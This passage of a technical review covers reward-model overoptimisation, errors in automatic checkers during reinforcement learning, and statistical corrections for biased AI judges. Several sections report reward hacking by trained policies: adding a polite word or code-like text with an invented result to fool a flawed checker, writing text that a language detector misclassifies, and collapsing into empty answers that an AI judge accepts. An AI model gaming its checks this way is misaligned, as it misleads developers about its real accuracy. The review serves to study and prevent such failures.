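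They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak reward as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

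The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the gold model's preference. This is encouraging for anyone with noisy raters, but the noise was again not biased toward any feature of the answers. Labels were wrong most often when two answers were almost equally good, so choosing the worse one mattered little. The experiment also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer could do only with trusted labels.

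As training proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. New comparisons of these answers can correct some of the reward model's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining repeatedly on updated feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less. But if the raters still have the same bias, every new batch of labels would presumably contain it.

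### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who notice that a reward model favours long answers often subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, and repeated each version four times.

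| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused both to change.

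Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other and with quality, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through one will earn it through another. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact. It also used a small policy and a single reward model.

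Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

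Such side effects are hard to detect because the usual tests run a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and training will produce different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They do this by constructing cases that have identical test results and differ only in the starting model, but in which training turns out well in some and badly in others.

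They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers in a standard test set. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. When a policy used the corrected rewards to choose between answers, the results improved in some cases and got worse in others.

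None of the 30 surveyed published works on reducing bias reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Some of the methods may still have worked. Twelve of the works reported better results from the optimised policy but did not measure whether other biases had grown.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction under optimisation, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and starting from at least two different models. Developers should then report correctness alongside any change in length, confidence and sycophancy, including the features the correction did not target. They should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the optimisation pressure. Even a thorough test covers only the biases someone has chosen to measure. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty would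 need the same test, since it too changes the reward for a single feature.

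## How errors in automatic checkers affect training

When a program can test an answer, developers can train a model on the program's results instead of on raters' preferences. Random errors in those results mainly slow training, but errors that depend on some feature of the answer can do far more harm, because the model can learn to produce that feature.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, usually four to sixteen, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward,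 the policy learns nothing from that question.

### Why random errors multiply the signal by J

If a checker's errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward equal to the checker's sensitivity, and an incorrect answer earns one minus its specificity. The gap between these averages is $J$. For the example judge from earlier sections, the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, so $J$ is 0.6. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.6, so correct answers earn 0.3 more than the average and incorrect ones 0.3 less. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5. The errors weaken the push towards correct answers by 40% but do not change its direction.

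Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to derive an equation for $p$, the share of the policy's answers to a question that are incorrect:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change sign, so it determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero. If $J$ is zero, correct and incorrect answers receive the same average reward and the policy only drifts. If $J$ is negative, incorrect answers receive a higher average reward and their share grows until they dominate. As long as $J$ is positive, the equation implies that noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

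To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' pass/fail results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
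| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. But each run made only two passes through the data, so the results do not show whether the noisy runs would have reached 20.8% with more training.

The equation suggests why the two checkers with a $J$ of 0.3 gave different results. When few answers are correct, a checker that rejects most of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones gives nearly every answer a 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, and dividing by it magnifies the few rewards of 1. If 13% of answers are correct, $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 for this checker, which only makes false rejections, and 0.68 for the one that only makes false acceptances. Once most answers are correct, $J/\sigma$ is higher for the other checker, so which kind of random error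 does more harm depends on how good the policy already is.

Rad and colleagues show that with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller $J$ leaves the policy closer to the starting model. With this penalty, even random errors lower the final accuracy, and longer training does not recover it.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

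This analysis is less useful when the error rates change during training. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. If 5% of incorrect answers contain the phrase when training starts, the checker's $J$ is 0.95. But including the phrase earns the reward even when the answer is wrong, so training can make the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts everything and $J$ is zero.

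Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested deliberately flawed automatic checkers on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers a program can compute. They trained two models with these checkers for 500 steps, then measured the models' accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
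| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors delayed learning, and OLMo had still not fully caught up by the end. The checker that penalized a formatting mark did little harm because the policy stopped using the mark.

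Systematic false positives were much more damaging. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. The same happened when the checker accepted answers for containing the polite opening word, which the policy added to answers that were otherwise mostly sound. When the checker accepted answers for containing the name of the programming language, the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed.

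The collapse happened even though $J$ was never negative. This checker accepted every correct answer, so the worst outcome $J$ could predict was a standstill. The equation fails to predict the collapse because it assumes that all incorrect answers are equally likely to be rewarded, whereas here the likelihood depended on a feature that usually came with a wrong answer.

To predict which features cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage. They work out each answer's advantage using the true verdicts, then average it over the answers that have the feature. A positive value means that answers with the feature tend to be better than others to the same question. They trained OLMo once for each of 51 short phrases that a checker would wrongly reward. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

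| Share of answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, whether they were rare or common. Phrases associated with incorrect answers caused a collapse when common but faded away harmlessly when rare. Each phrase was tested in only one run, so the threshold between rare and common is uncertain.

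A low error rate at the start therefore does little to protect training. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. It made fewer false acceptances at first than a checker that accepted them on both sides, but the trained policy was worse, probably because the rewards pushed it to overestimate or underestimate consistently. By contrast, a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, and so rejected nearly everything at first, only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. But if a checker rejects every correct answer on some subject, whatever its form, the policy cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

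The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. It changed somewhat in a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never named the programming language, so the checker error involving that name did no harm, but accepting near misses usually made the model's accuracy collapse instead of level off. The outcome therefore depends on what the model tends to write as well as on the checker.

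These were artificial errors on a single task. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi describe both outcomes with real checkers. In one study, five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

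The type of checker is a rough guide to the risk. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while AI judges more often accept incorrect ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Such a judge is especially risky if the policy can find incorrect answers that the judge accepts.

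### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about noisy rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that a policy could learn well despite many wrong verdicts, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found substantial losses.

| Study | Errors | Policy and task | Result |
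|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All verdicts in a group flipped, at random, 20% of the time | Qwen3 8B, Python | Average score within 1 point of clean training |
| Plesner and colleagues | Errors of a small AI judge | Qwen3 8B, Python | Best score 0.70, against 0.90 with clean rewards |
| Zhu and Kang | Every answer key wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 8.5 to 10 points below clean training |
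| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of answer keys | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points below training on corrected keys |

Flipping every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-f) - f = 1-2f$ times its clean value. This factor is $J$, which is 0.6 when 20% of groups are flipped, so the policy should still improve. The small loss is uncertain because Plesner and colleagues used only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below clean training to 1.8 points above it. They do not claim to have found a safe error rate, and performance fell substantially once the flip rate reached 40%.

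Zhu and Kang studied answer keys that stayed wrong throughout training. They also found a flaw in earlier evidence that models can learn from entirely wrong keys. When they rechecked one dataset of supposedly wrong keys, about 16% of the keys were correct.

Gupta and Joshi argue that accounting for the structure of the errors resolves most of the conflict, because random flips differ from wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes. Plesner and colleagues' results partly support this. Rewards from the small AI judge kept rising while the true score fell from 0.70 to 0.65, much like the overoptimisation of reward models. Structure also seemed to matter among random errors. At a 10% flip rate, flipping whole groups gave an average best score of 0.89, while flipping each answer's verdicts separately gave 0.86, although $J$ was 0.8 in both cases. The 0.86 average comes from only two runs.

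But part of the conflict comes from comparing different error rates. When 10% of the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, no more than the random flips might have caused. When half of the keys were wrong, the methods they tested finished 3 to 7 points below clean training. Flipping half of all verdicts at random would be worse because it would reduce $J$ to zero, whereas a wrong key affects only its own question, so the policy can still learn from the other half.

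Zhu and Kang's policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones, although the survey classifies wrong keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit. The policy could match them easily because they were mistakes it was already likely to make. On a question with a wrong key, $J$ is negative because the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one. The trained model still did better than the untrained one on first attempts at new problems. Along with the wrong answers, it may have learned useful habits, such as putting its answer in the right format. Training that rewarded only the format worked at least as well.

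Random errors can also do substantial harm. The survey reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped at random, even though $J$ was 0.4. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of that loss to the training set-up, which penalised distance from the starting model and lacked a commonly used limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit raised the score under noise by about six points.

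The structure of the errors therefore explains well why some policies collapse under a checker that looks accurate. It explains the size of smaller losses less well, because those also depend on the error rate, the model and the training set-up. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, which shows how much a result can depend on the starting model.

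### Scores that are not calibrated

Some checkers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one for models that fix software, and worked out how poor calibration distorts training. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, let $r$ be its score, and let $\nabla \log \pi$ be the change to the policy that makes the answer more likely. In the simplest kind of training, the ideal and the actual updates are

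$$\text{ideal} = \mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla\log\pi] \qquad\qquad \text{actual} = \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's answers. If the scores are calibrated, the share of correct answers among those with score $r$ is also $r$, and Shum and colleagues conclude that the two updates are equal. If not, they give the bias as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[c \mid r])\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

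For example, if only 60% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, training pushes the policy towards each of them by 0.3 too much.

The conclusion also requires that, among answers with the same score, correctness be unrelated to the direction of the update. The calibrated judge from earlier that scored every answer 0.6 would not favor any answer over another, so the average update would be zero. Conversely, a checker that scores every answer 0.2 too high is poorly calibrated, but the error cancels. Poor calibration does harm when it overrates some answers relative to others.

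A checker used for training has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Shum and colleagues compared two checkers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The checker that failed had about three times the calibration error, but it was also worse at scoring correct attempts above incorrect ones. The experiment shows that a checker can be good at picking the best attempt and still give a poor training signal, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse was due to calibration. Calibration can also change during training, because the policy's answers change.

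### Correcting the update

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards:

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{r - (1 - \text{specificity})}{J}$$

With the example judge, an accepted answer gets 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. Correct answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, which is 0. These averages match a perfect checker's, but individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as $J$ shrinks. GRPO would also undo the correction, because subtracting the group average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes $J$. The published methods therefore apply their corrections after this normalization.

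*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the two error rates from labelled examples and uses them to correct the policy update. This recovered the lost performance in tests with simulated random errors. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models. They also describe a method that needs only the rate of false rejections. It estimates this rate by using a small model to recheck about 10% of rejected answers. With real checkers, this method gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points over training on the rule-based checker alone.

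Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang used their wrong keys to test the method based on false rejections. It did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates. On the database queries, it finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on corrected keys, and for one model it was clearly worse than no correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. If a policy did learn to trigger them, a correction based on the initial error rates would soon be out of date. Updating the rates would not help once the checker accepted everything, because $J$ would be zero.

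Another remedy, which requires no estimate of the error rates, is to use a perfect checker for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when one step in ten used the perfect checker, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the policy learned to solve the sums but also kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker. Once the flawed checker accepted every answer, its steps no longer changed the policy, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker.

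## Correcting an estimate with a small set of trusted labels

Researchers can remove a judge's bias if they can estimate it, but collecting more labels from the same judge does not reduce it. A small set of trusted labels lets them estimate the bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with the true values. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the set to estimate the judge's two error rates, then uses those rates to estimate the true rate from the one the judge reported. Prediction-powered inference uses the set to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the score.

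### Solving for the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction in 1978, for researchers who wanted to know how common a disease was but had only an imperfect screening test. It is the misclassification formula solved for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

The example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it gives a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time. The correction recovers the model's true accuracy, since (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50.

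This correction is exact only if the error rates are exact, and a researcher has to estimate them. Suppose people check 200 answers and find 100 correct and 100 incorrect. On average the judge will reject 70 of the incorrect ones, but in one sample it might reject 75. The estimated specificity is then 0.75, and the corrected score is 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%. An error of five percentage points in the specificity is common, since the standard error of an estimate from 100 answers is almost that large.

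A confidence interval therefore has to allow for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the score. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $p$ is the measured rate on $n$ cheap labels, $q_0$ is the specificity estimated from $m_0$ incorrect answers, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity estimated from $m_1$ correct ones. With 10,000 cheap labels and 100 trusted labels of each kind, the standard error is 0.046. The 200 trusted labels alone, without any judge, would give a standard error of 0.035.

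The correction does worse than using no judge at all because it uses the trusted labels only to estimate how the judge errs, and ignores the direct evidence that 100 of the 200 answers were correct. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge labels are unlimited, the correction can be more precise than the trusted labels alone only if both rates exceed about 0.854. Even with both at 0.9, it is more precise only for true scores between 17% and 83%.

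The correction does fix the bias, however. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge answers from six older chatbots on Chatbot Arena, and treated human users' votes as the truth. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the comparisons and repeated this 100 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the repetitions, though they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

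A researcher can narrow the interval by choosing how many correct and how many incorrect answers to include in the trusted set. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the example judge and a measured rate of 50%, their rule gives about 17 incorrect answers for every 10 correct ones.

### Subtracting the average error

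Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in *Science* in 2023. For an average, it takes one line:

$$\hat\theta = \text{average cheap label} + \text{average of (trusted} - \text{cheap) on the trusted set}$$

The example judge marks 60% of 10,000 answers correct. People then label a separate random sample of 200 answers, which the judge also grades. If people mark 100 of them correct and the judge marks 120 correct, the judge's score is 10 percentage points too high, and the corrected score is 60% − 10%, or 50%. This method does not estimate sensitivity or specificity.

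The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts. One comes from the judge's labels and is only 0.24 / 10,000 in the example. The other comes from the difference between the trusted labels and the judge's labels. That difference is zero whenever the judge is right, so for a good judge it varies less than the true values do. In the example its variance is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the true values, and the standard error falls from 0.035 to 0.031.

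A weighted version, called PPI++ in the literature, improves on this by deciding how far to trust the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \text{average trusted label} + \lambda\,(\text{average cheap label, large set} - \text{average cheap label, trusted set})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Suppose that, by chance, people accept 104 of the 200 answers in the trusted sample (52%) and the judge accepts 126 (63%). The judge accepts only 60% of the large set, so the sample probably has a higher share of correct answers than the large set. The plain version subtracts the three-point difference and gives 49%. But an answer is correct 75% of the time when the judge accepts it and 12.5% of the time when the judge rejects it, so each extra acceptance raises the expected number of correct answers by only 0.625. The best $\lambda$ is slightly lower, at 0.61,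 because the large set is finite. Using it subtracts 1.8 points and gives 50.2%.

The gain depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of trusted labels that would be equally informative on their own:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

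Here $m$ is the number of trusted labels and $N$ is the total number of items. For the example judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so combining 200 trusted labels with the judge's labels gives the same precision as about 316 trusted labels alone.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.046 | 116 |
| Trusted labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.031 | 257 |
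| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.028 | 316 |

Unlimited cheap labels would raise the last figure only to 320. Once the cheap set is fifty times the size of the trusted set, a team that wants more precision has to buy more trusted labels or improve the judge.

The order in the table holds more generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for yes/no labels and large random samples, the plain method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator has lower variance than the weighted one.

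The same paper tests the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. It uses 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as trusted labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the weighted method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole scale. But the usual formula gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many trusted labels alone, without the judges. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and using judges this weak apparently did not reduce the human labeling needed.

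### What the trusted labels must represent

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the trusted set as on the answers being scored, though the share of correct answers may differ between the two. Prediction-powered inference requires the trusted set to be a random sample of the answers being scored. It makes no assumption about how the judge errs, so it can handle a judge that favours long answers or makes more errors on one topic.

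Suppose a team reuses trusted labels from an earlier model's answers, 75% of which were correct. The example judge's errors on those answers cancel out, so its average error is zero. The plain method therefore subtracts nothing and reports 60% for a new model whose true score is 50%. The weighted method reports 66% because it starts from the old model's 75%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both models' answers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the trusted set from 25% to 75%.

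If the judge's error rates depend on length and the new model writes longer answers, Rogan–Gladen fails too. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group, and then combining the results. This works only for features that someone has thought to measure, while a fresh random sample also covers the others.

If a team reviews the judge's disagreements with the trusted labels and then adjusts the judge's prompt, the judge will do unusually well on those items, and the measured error will be too small even if the sample was random. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on separate data. He also recommends at least 30 trusted labels for each condition, and his software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

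Correction still matters when the judge and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on uncorrected scores, false positives on five-point scales were most frequent when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This may be because a consistent judge adds little noise, so a small bias towards one group produces a statistically significant difference.

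Correction can also recover a real effect. Arawjo simulated a judge that gives longer text higher scores and had it score feedback written in two styles on a 25-point scale. The plainer style was 1.5 points better but shorter, and the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. With 15 trusted labels for each style, the corrected difference was 1.43 points in favor of the plainer style, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83, which would have reassured most researchers.

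### Regressions and unequal sampling

Social scientists usually want a regression coefficient, such as the effect of a writer's gender on how polite a text seems. Prediction-powered inference extends to this case by correcting the equations that define the coefficient. Design-based supervised learning takes another route and corrects each label before running the regression. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, describe it as follows. The researcher decides the probability $\pi$ that an expert will label each text. A statistical model then predicts the expert's label from the cheap label and other known features. If $g$ is that prediction and $y$ is the expert's label, the corrected label is

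$$\tilde y = g + \frac{r}{\pi}\,(y - g)$$

where $r$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise.

Suppose experts label 2% of the answers at random, and the prediction for an answer the judge accepts is 0.75. An accepted answer without an expert label gets 0.75. One that an expert finds correct gets 0.75 + 0.25/0.02, or 13.25, and one that an expert finds incorrect gets −36.75. These values make no sense for single answers, but they average out to the true share correct. They are so large because each expert label has to correct the predictions for 50 answers. The average stays right even if the prediction model is poor, because the researcher knows the sampling probabilities, and the method is named after this sampling design.

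Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning on four collections of text, with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. They measured how close each method came to the coefficients that a full set of expert labels would give. Averaged over all the tests, prediction-powered inference was more accurate than the expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate still. But on a collection about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not explain this, and agreement between the experts and the models did not predict it. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so a small project has less to gain than the average results would imply.

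A researcher can sample texts for trusted labeling more heavily where the judge is most likely to be wrong, as long as each text's chance of selection is known. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the language model how confident it is in each label. They train a second model to predict the squared error from that confidence, and send each text to a human with a probability proportional to the square root of the prediction. Each human-labeled text is then weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, so a text with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

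In their tests on politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. The reduction depends on the model's confidence being informative. If it is not, the method wastes some effort but remains valid. A valid method may not give a useful answer, because corrected regressions in the replications of social-science studies still missed many real differences.

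### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the work

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far such methods can reduce the number of trusted labels needed. For yes/no labels and random samples, no unbiased method has a lower variance than weighted prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, that method makes each trusted label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ trusted labels used alone. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so this factor is at most two.

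An example shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. Without the judge, a researcher has to estimate how often the model errs, which is 10% of the time. With the judge, the researcher has to estimate the judge's average error, and the judge also errs 10% of the time. The second task is no easier than the first, so plain prediction-powered inference saves nothing. The weighted version can save something, but how much depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

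| The judge's 100 mistakes | $\rho^2$ | Most that 100 trusted labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| Rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 incorrect ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Accepts all 100 incorrect answers | 0 | 100 |

The first judge is useful because its rejections include every real mistake. The last has the same agreement rate, but it accepts everything, which makes it useless.

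Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2024. The best possible factor stayed below two in almost every case, including some where the judge was slightly stronger than the model it graded. With yes/no labels, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The factor rose when judges reported probabilities instead of verdicts, but it did not exceed two for models at least as good as the judge. These judges are old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones. A laboratory that has just trained its best model will usually have no better model to judge it.

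If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises to $2/\varepsilon$. For a model that fails 20% of the time and a judge that errs 5% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is a quarter and the bound is eight. The actual factor can be lower, and would be only four if all the judge's mistakes were rejections of correct answers.

A judge can be that much better when it is a leading model grading a small, cheap one, when grading is easier than answering (as when the judge can see a worked solution), or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised grader. Dorner and colleagues also considered sampling separately from groups of easy and hard items. In their tests of the strongest models, this rarely raised the factor above two compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

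Arawjo offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to use a judge. At a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, adding the judge improves precision about as much as having one and a half times as many trusted labels. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to count on, and a researcher may as well analyse the trusted labels alone. The example judge is right 80% of the time, but its $\rho^2$ of 0.375 is just short of Arawjo's target of 0.4.

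### Weak judges and silent judges

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so it magnifies every error in its inputs when J is small. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 has a J of 0.1. With 10,000 labels from this judge, 200 trusted labels and a true score of 50%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.35, and its 95% interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Plain prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.048, which is worse than the 0.035 from the trusted labels alone. The weighted version sets $\lambda$ to about 0.1, which gives the judge's labels very little influence, and its standard error matches that of the trusted labels alone.

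In the extreme case, a judge never reports a defect. If a company runs it on 10,000 outputs of a live product, it will find none, whatever the true defect rate. Its sensitivity to defects is 0 and its specificity is 1, so J is 0 and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Prediction-powered inference still works. If people check 200 random outputs and find four defects, the estimate is 2%, which comes entirely from the trusted labels.

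The correction can fail if the trusted sample is too small. If the true defect rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 200 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no defects. The people and the judge then agree on every item, so the estimated correction is zero and the formula gives a defect rate of 0% with no uncertainty, even though 200 clean outputs are compatible with a defect rate of up to about 1.5%.

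Arawjo warns about perfect agreement in small samples and suggests adding two invented items to the trusted set for each condition, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but gives the interval some width. For rare defects, it also helps to look for known failures and test whether the judge can detect them.

### Sharing one calibration between models

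A team that compares many models would like to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the rates are the same for every model. The constant in the formula then cancels, and the corrected difference between two models is the measured difference divided by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the rates across models can give badly wrong results.

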